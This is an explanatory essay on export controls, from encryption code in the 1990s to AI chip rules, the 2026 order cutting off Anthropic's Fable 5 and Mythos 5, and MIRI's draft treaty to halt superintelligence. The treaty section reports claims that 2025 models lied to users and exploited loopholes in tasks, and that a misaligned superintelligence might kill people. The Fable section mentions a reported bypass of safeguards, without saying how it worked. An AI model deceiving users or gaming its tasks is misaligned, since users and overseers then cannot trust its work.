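Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any data into a short fingerprint. He wrote Snuffle, a program of fewer than four printed pages that turned a hash function into a cipher, partly to show that the distinction made no sense. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish it, even as an academic paper. After he sued, the department dropped the licence requirement for the paper but kept it for the code.

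Bernstein won in the district court, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. She held that the rules violated the constitutional protection of free speech because they forced cryptographers to get permission before publishing, set no firm deadline for a decision and allowed no appeal to a court. She stressed that the holding was narrow and that much software expresses nothing. The dissenting judge thought that most people who wanted encryption code wanted it for its function, and that exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

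In September 1999 the court withdrew the judgment so that it could rehear the case, but it sent the case back to the original three judges after the government relaxed the rules. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could put his code on his website. Karn had already lost his free speech claim in a Washington court. Another appeals court held in April 2000 that source code is protected speech, but added that national security might still justify restricting it. American courts therefore never settled whether the controls were constitutional.

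### The relaxation of 1996 to 2000

The administration loosened the controls in steps, but at every stage it kept stricter rules for a few countries (seven by the end) that it accused of supporting terrorism.

| Date | What American companies could export |
|---|---|
| **Before December 1996** | 40-bit keys, with exceptions such as banks |
| **December 1996** | 56-bit keys if the maker promised to develop key recovery within two years, and any length with key recovery |
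| **December 1998** | 56-bit keys without that promise, and any length to more users, such as insurers and health companies |
| **January 2000** | Any length to almost all non-government buyers, after a technical review |
| **October 2000** | Any length to governments as well in 23 countries, including the European Union's members |

Foreign competition was a major reason the United States relaxed its controls. A 1997 survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, alongside 963 American ones. Two years later, George Washington University counted more than 800 foreign products from 35 countries. At least 167 of them used strong encryption, so foreign buyers could get it without an American supplier. In October 2000, the US government chose a cipher by Belgian scientists as its new encryption standard.

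Other governments gave Washington little help. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to review mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. But each country applied its own rules, and several were dropping their key recovery requirements. In the United States, more than 250 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives co-sponsored a bill to free encryption exports, though it never reached a full House vote.

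The best-known estimate of the economic cost came from the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank that promoted American industrial competitiveness. In 1998 it forecast that existing policy would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. Campaigners against the controls had an interest in a large number, and this one included much more than lost sales. It also covered slower growth in industries that depended on encryption, savings that companies would miss by using the internet less, and indirect effects on everyone else. The range was wide, and the forecast was never tested because the policy changed in 2000.

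In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the end of the controls to court rulings and executive action. The court rulings probably mattered less. The government was already loosening the controls in 1996 and 1998 under pressure from industry, and the only appeals court judgment that had struck down the rules was withdrawn before the main relaxation. The lawsuits may have had more influence on the exemption in the January 2000 rules for source code published free of charge.

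### What the agencies feared, and what the delay was worth

In *Statement for the Record* (1999), Barbara McNamara, deputy director of the NSA, told Congress that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted, and that lifting export controls at once would lead adversaries to protect much of what the agency could then read. Because intelligence loses its value quickly, a message that takes months to decrypt may be worthless. Licensing also let the NSA see which products companies were exporting, to whom and for what purpose. The FBI, by contrast, wanted to keep wiretaps useful against drug traffickers, terrorists and child pornographers.

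Both agencies knew that strong encryption was already available. Crowell replied that few people used it. Supporters of key recovery added that even criminals with their own software would have to deal with banks and airlines, whose records the police could still read. They pointed out that criminals had kept using telephones for decades despite knowing about wiretaps. On this view, the controls only needed to keep strong encryption out of the products that most people use without thinking.

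The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption for several years. Netscape and Microsoft gave most foreign customers web browsers with only 40-bit encryption until the rules changed, and McNamara still described many communications as unencrypted eight years after PGP appeared. But the controls were only one cause of the delay. Crowell himself blamed the lack of trustworthy services for confirming who owned which key, and said that a good algorithm was perhaps 5 per cent of what users needed. In 2015, 15 years after the export limits ended, most of the web pages that Firefox users loaded were still unencrypted.

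The value of the delay is even harder to judge, because the evidence is in intercepted messages that the agencies keep secret. McNamara's warning was plausible, but she was defending her agency's powers. The agencies seem to have adapted later. Documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA was spending heavily on ways around commercial encryption, including efforts to get weaknesses built into products.

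### The export-grade legacy

Browsers and web servers had to work with the weak foreign versions, so programmers built in support for them. Much of that support stayed after 2000 because removing it might break connections with old software and leaving it in seemed harmless. In 2015 researchers found two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let attackers use this leftover support to weaken the encryption between modern browsers and websites.

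When researchers disclosed FREAK in March 2015, more than a third of the encrypted websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable. Logjam, disclosed in May, affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular sites. These figures count vulnerable sites, not sites that were attacked. Software makers issued fixes, but they shared the blame because they had kept the weak code for 15 years after the law stopped requiring it. Still, the export rules had created the weakness, which exposed Americans as well as the foreigners whose messages the NSA had wanted to read.

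### Encryption code and model weights

An AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are as easy to copy as PGP was. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Once the developer or a thief has published the weights, a government cannot use export rules to recall them, just as the Customs Service could not recall PGP.

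The free speech argument is weaker for model weights. Fletcher's reasoning depended on people writing and reading source code to exchange ideas. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and even experts can interpret only a little of them. A court might well follow the dissenting judge and treat weights as a machine. Papers and code that explain how to train a model would have a stronger claim to protection.

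The benefits of letting the technology spread may also differ between encryption and AI. Encryption mainly protects its users, and it does harm indirectly, by hiding crimes and plots that people must still carry out by other means. A capable AI model can also help defenders, but it may directly help an attacker carry out an attack. The good outcome of relaxing controls on encryption, which online shopping and banking now depend on, is therefore limited evidence about AI.

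Encryption and AI differ most in what it takes to build them from scratch. One programmer with a personal computer wrote PGP from published mathematics, so the US government had no scarce input to control. Training a frontier AI model requires advanced chips. Governments can restrict these, as the United States has done, for as long as few companies can make them and training requires so many. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck because the main techniques are well known, but a rival that knows the techniques still needs the chips.

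## US export controls on AI chips and AI models

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. In June 2026 it also used export law to cut off access to two AI models for 18 days. Like nuclear safeguards, the chip rules control a scarce physical input. The June order controlled the use of finished models, which the United States had never attempted.

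### Why chips are a chokepoint

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models but owns no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's best chips, using machines that print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells those machines. Three firms supply almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

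A country that loses access to this supply chain has to rebuild several difficult industries at once. Most of the chain is outside the United States, but the United States claims legal authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used American software or equipment, and nearly every advanced factory uses both. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has also kept ASML from sending any of its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

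### What the rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), began to require licences for selling China the best AI chips and the equipment for advanced chip factories. The move attracted little media attention at the time, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

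BIS scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. Its successor, the H100, scores about 15,800. But the limit applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia legally sold China the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

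In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and added a limit on performance per square millimetre, so that companies could not avoid the controls by combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, about 15 per cent of the H100's score. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, which makes it good at running trained models. A published threshold tells chip designers exactly how much performance they can offer, but a vaguer rule would leave honest exporters unsure what they could sell.

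### Reversals since 2025

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| **January 2025** | President Biden's "diffusion rule" requires licences for advanced chips almost worldwide, limits how many most countries may buy, and covers the weights of the largest closed models |
| **April–May 2025** | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20 and announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
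| **July–August 2025** | It allows H20 sales again, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| **December 2025–January 2026** | It allows sales of the stronger H200 case by case, in return for 25 per cent |
| **November 2026** | BIS restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies and formally repeals the diffusion rule |

The H200 has the same computing score as the H100, so the December 2025 decision let China buy chips more than six times as powerful as the H20. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approved huge sales to Chinese companies. Fewer chips arrived than were approved, because the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying them. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, although it earned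 $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026.

Charging a share of the revenue is hard to reconcile with the security argument. If a chip is dangerous for China to have, a payment to the US Treasury does not make it safer. Supporters of the sales argue more convincingly that selling slightly older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

### Smuggled and rented chips

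Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes largely from court cases, online listings and what traders tell reporters.

A different kind of evidence gives a similar figure. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in three months of 2025, or about $4 billion a year at that rate. At roughly $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $4.2 billion. The two figures cover different years, so they may agree partly by luck.

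Legal sales may have given China as much computing power as smuggling did. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell China about a million H20s in 2024. Each H20 has 15 per cent of the computing power of an H100, so a million would have matched about 150,000 H100s. That is close to the median estimate of the number of chips smuggled, if most of those were comparable to H100s.

Smugglers use simple methods. In a case that American prosecutors announced in December 2025, workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In another, prosecutors alleged that traders had set out dummy servers for auditors to count. BIS has had few people to catch them, and in 2025 it reportedly had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Nash reports that by late November 2026 BIS had restricted seven Asian firms while federal investigators looked into illegal rerouting.

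The biggest known leak came from the chip manufacturer TSMC. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, found that TSMC had made more than two million processor cores that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, obtained through intermediaries. Each core has roughly a third of an H100's computing score. Even if Huawei lost many of them in assembly, the cores probably gave China more computing power than a year of smuggling.

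Renting chips was easier still, and mostly legal. A Chinese company could use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without any chip entering China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, was meant to close this route. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives access to a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

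National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points on the BIS scale, or about 760 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which is 2.7 times the threshold. A company could still rent enough chips for smaller projects without a licence.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Front companies have defeated paperwork checks like this before.

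### A law to track chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would also require companies to verify where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to do this: inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

The strictest version uses the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore. Smugglers can delay a reply but cannot speed it up unless they can copy the secret key that identifies the chip. The method would not reveal who was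 renting the chip or what it was computing.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some overseas data centres would have to use its existing tool for checking chips' location and identity, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible, though a tool that Nvidia runs for its own customers is easier to build than one that must resist determined smugglers.

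The Senate has included the bill and two others in the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would also ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to keep all three bills in the final text, but Congress had not yet passed it.

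### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Both accounts suggest that the controls hindered DeepSeek, and Liang had little reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy.

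DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The success of DeepSeek's models in early 2025 convinced many people that the controls had failed, but it is better evidence that the first threshold was badly set. DeepSeek also wrote unusually efficient software, partly because chips were scarce. It published many of its methods, so American companies could use them too, with more chips.

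By 2026 Chinese developers were still releasing models within months of comparable American ones, so the controls have clearly not kept China out of frontier AI. They may have done more to limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, which comparisons of each country's best model do not measure. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much more advanced Chinese companies would be without the controls, and chip smuggling, renting and stockpiling, along with changes of policy, have made the effect harder to measure.

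### Whether they speed up Chinese chipmaking

The most common objection is that the controls give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which then earn the money and experience to catch up. The economist Martin Chorzempa says in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that export controls always "encourage the development of alternative suppliers". Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but Huawei's AI chips do sell much better when Nvidia's are unavailable.

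Defenders of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. It set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014 and has spent heavily on the industry since. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 and H200 again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them, so American sales would not necessarily weaken the effort.

A ban on chips raises demand for Chinese substitutes, while a ban on chipmaking machines limits how many substitutes China can make. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, compared with the millions that Nvidia sells. Reuters reported later that year that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine but did not expect it to produce working chips before 2028.

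The objection is therefore strongest against restricting chips while leaving chipmaking machines available. ASML still expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, mostly from older types of machine that can make fairly advanced chips at a higher cost. If China does master the whole supply chain, the chokepoint will be gone and the controls will only have delayed China's progress.

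### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for every customer that night.

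The government's reasons come from officials and allies speaking to the press. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness".

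Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the bypass was narrow and had revealed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic had a great deal to lose, as it had recently filed for a stock market listing and its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion.

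Anthropic later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that older and weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. If so, blocking foreigners' access to Fable 5 did not keep that ability from them. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested its safeguards and found them very strong. But neither side has published the report, so outsiders cannot tell how much the bypass unlocked.

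On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that the company had also committed to finding and addressing security problems. Anthropic promised the government early access to powerful new models for testing. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

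### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence when its product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The government had used such private letters before, including to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

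Lawyers saw three new elements in this export control, the first of which was its target. The law firm Mayer Brown writes in Mondaq (2026) that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The diffusion rule had covered only model weights, and nobody had enforced it.

The second was the idea that using a model over the internet is an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on somebody else's servers is not an export, because the user never receives the software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests it thought existing law did not cover it.

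The third was that the regulation concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, including a Canadian programmer working for an American company.

Supporters of the order could argue that access to a model lets a rival copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form as an export, even though experts can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

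Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes another legal argument the government could make. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answers might qualify if they helped somebody build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face, but thinks Congress should set standards and a process if the government wants to switch models on and off.

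No court decided the question. Legion, which makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). A divided appeals court has ruled for the Pentagon in a separate dispute over its decision to exclude Anthropic's models from military supply chains, but that ruling did not test the June order.

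### What the order achieved and what it cost

The order was easy to enforce because the weights of both models stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented. The company could cut off every user within hours, and anyone could check that it had done so. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. The episode shows that a closed model, unlike an open-weight one, also has a chokepoint as long as one company runs it and nobody steals the weights.

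There are no reports of anyone evading the order, and there was little opportunity to do so because both models were switched off. Customers could move to other models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8.

Nobody has shown that the order prevented an attack. According to Anthropic's tests, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, but if Sacks is right, closing it quickly was valuable. The order did get Anthropic to build a better filter within three weeks, though the threat of an order might have achieved the same. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic would have cooperated without the order.

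The harms are easier to see. Everyone lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, including Americans whom the order did not cover. Legion told the court that it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development", though as a plaintiff it had reason to exaggerate the harm. Network defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, so a measure against hacking also hindered some of the people who prevent it. About 200 firms had had access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

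Foreign customers also learned that an American official could cut off their access to a model overnight. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that this undermined the government's programme to promote American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Nobody has measured how many customers changed suppliers as a result.

The order was about as extraordinary as an intervention can be on Kapoor and Narayanan's scale. It was meant to prevent harm that had not yet occurred, restricted millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and was issued in a private letter without a vote or a hearing. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could volunteer new models for up to a month of government testing before release. After the June letter, taking part looked less voluntary. At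 the administration's request, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

Even Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". No such law exists yet. The November 2026 rule removed the diffusion rule's control on model weights from the regulations and did not replace it. But in the same rule, BIS claimed the power to regulate remote access to chips, which departs from its earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had pressed Congress for a law granting that power. Until Congress or a court settles the matter, the Commerce Department could send another AI company a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic.

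## The 2025 draft agreement to halt work on superintelligence

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, proposed a treaty to keep anyone from building superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty in fifteen articles. It would stop everyone at the same level, whereas American chip controls hold back some countries and let others go on training larger models. No government has taken up the draft, but it is still the most detailed plan for strict control of AI, with thresholds and deadlines that outsiders can check by arithmetic.

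### Why the drafters want a halt

The draft's premise comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Training adjusts a model's weights until it performs well, but nobody can reliably tell from the weights what goals the model will pursue. A misaligned superintelligence might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved even far easier problems, since models in 2025 still lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks.

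Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies a halt, because nuclear regulators take strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Governments could therefore support a halt without sharing the book's near-certainty. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent.

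The same survey implies that most respondents put the chance below 10 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, dismisses the fear of extinction and argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI, like earlier technologies, to spread slowly enough for people to keep control of it. The comparison with nuclear safety is also limited, because engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail. No such records exist for superintelligence, so any percentage, whether 1 or 20, is an opinion.

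*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that the book argues much less fully for two further claims than for the danger itself: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments need one now. The draft agreement says more about timing, arguing that nobody can predict when in training a dangerous ability will appear, so governments cannot wait and stop just before it does. Once a dangerous model exists, they would have to police its use as well as its training, which is more intrusive.

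The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and broadly agree on what works. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Some AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI systems do it. The drafters reply that early systems may not be capable enough, and that building more capable ones to help means taking the risk the research is supposed to remove.

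### What the draft would forbid

The main limits are on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication, and 10²⁴ FLOP is a million billion billion of them.

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No permission needed |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| **Above 10²³ FLOP of post-training** | Banned |
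| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Banned |

The draft agreement limits post-training, the further training of a model after its initial training, separately because companies have already released the weights of many powerful models. Governments cannot recall those weights, but they can forbid anyone from greatly improving the models.

Before a monitored run, a developer would report its code, data and expected computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical agency could ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The agency could also exempt work it considers safe, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

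The next rules are meant to stop people from secretly breaking these limits. Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

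Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory until it was installed at a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to each other fairly freely. Selling chipmaking machines would require the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could use the machines to build its own chip industry and then leave the treaty.

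The draft also restricts research on four subjects: better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, the manufacture of AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The technical agency would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which to ban. Nobody could do, fund, publish or teach the banned research. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

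An executive council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern by consensus, which would give those two governments great power over everyone else's technology. If the council suspected a hidden site, it could order a challenge inspection, and the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the order would also need consensus, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no such veto. The draft partly makes up for this veto by having both powers run their own intelligence efforts and by requiring members to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

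If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it had never joined the treaty. A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. Other countries could still attack it after it withdrew if it resumed the forbidden work.

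*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹ FLOP and six months' notice for withdrawal. It relied on governments to report their own hardware, left the enforcement agency to later negotiations and had no clause authorising force.

### Sixteen chips and a weakening limit

The drafters chose 16 chips so that a banned training run on an unmonitored cluster would take impractically long. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 16 H100s would perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

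- **To reach 10²² FLOP**, where monitoring begins, they would need 10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵), or about 1.56 million seconds. That is 18 days.
- **To reach 10²⁴ FLOP**, where the ban begins, they would need a hundred times as long, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues calculate training times of 7.3 days and two years, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. Few developers would want to spend two years training one model, but two years is a small safety margin for a halt that may last decades.

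Both calculations also assume that training methods stay the same. The drafters cite a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after three years what had taken 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at the start. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. A model that stayed within the treaty's limit could therefore be more capable than GPT-4 within three years.

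The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken just as fast. To keep the same assurance, governments would have to lower it from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers; if the limit kept falling at the same rate, a single home computer would exceed it after about four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They restrict research because the controls on chips would otherwise gradually stop working.

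The threefold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, that range implies a gain of between 6 and almost 150 times. The treaty might also slow progress even without a research ban, because researchers test new methods on large training runs, which it would restrict.

However, progress can come in jumps. According to the same study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as almost two years of ordinary progress. Governments could allow for steady improvement by lowering the thresholds every year, but they could not prepare for a jump like that. The drafters admit that an entirely different kind of AI that needed little computation would escape the limits.

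### What inspectors could check

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had put it into effect in November 2025. Nobody has tested this claim, but judging by their figures, it is most plausible for large data centres.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
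| **10,000** | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| **1,000** | 12 days | Day 10 |
| **100** | 117 days | Day 100 |
| **16** | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each target date, except those for the largest clusters, is roughly when a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. The timetable conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 chips and move it to a declared site. The drafters estimate that most countries would probably miss that deadline.

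Governments can already find the largest data centres. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see the substations, power lines and waste heat. Sales records show who bought chips, and an inspector inside a building can tell at once that it is a data centre. The drafters think that sites with 10,000 chips would also be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

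Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to learn what the chips are computing. The draft would require chips to be switched off wherever other checks fail, and inspectors can confirm that they are off. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so slow connections between chips can prevent training while an existing service keeps running. Site owners could also declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results match.

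Other methods need more development. The drafters would like tamper-resistant chips that inspectors could check remotely. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms secure enough to resist a capable government, and Scher and colleagues saw little progress in the following year. Until such chips exist, the treaty would depend on people at the sites.

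The drafters estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Even if there were only 100,000 and authorities found 99 per cent of them, the remaining 1,000 could complete a banned training run in 12 days.

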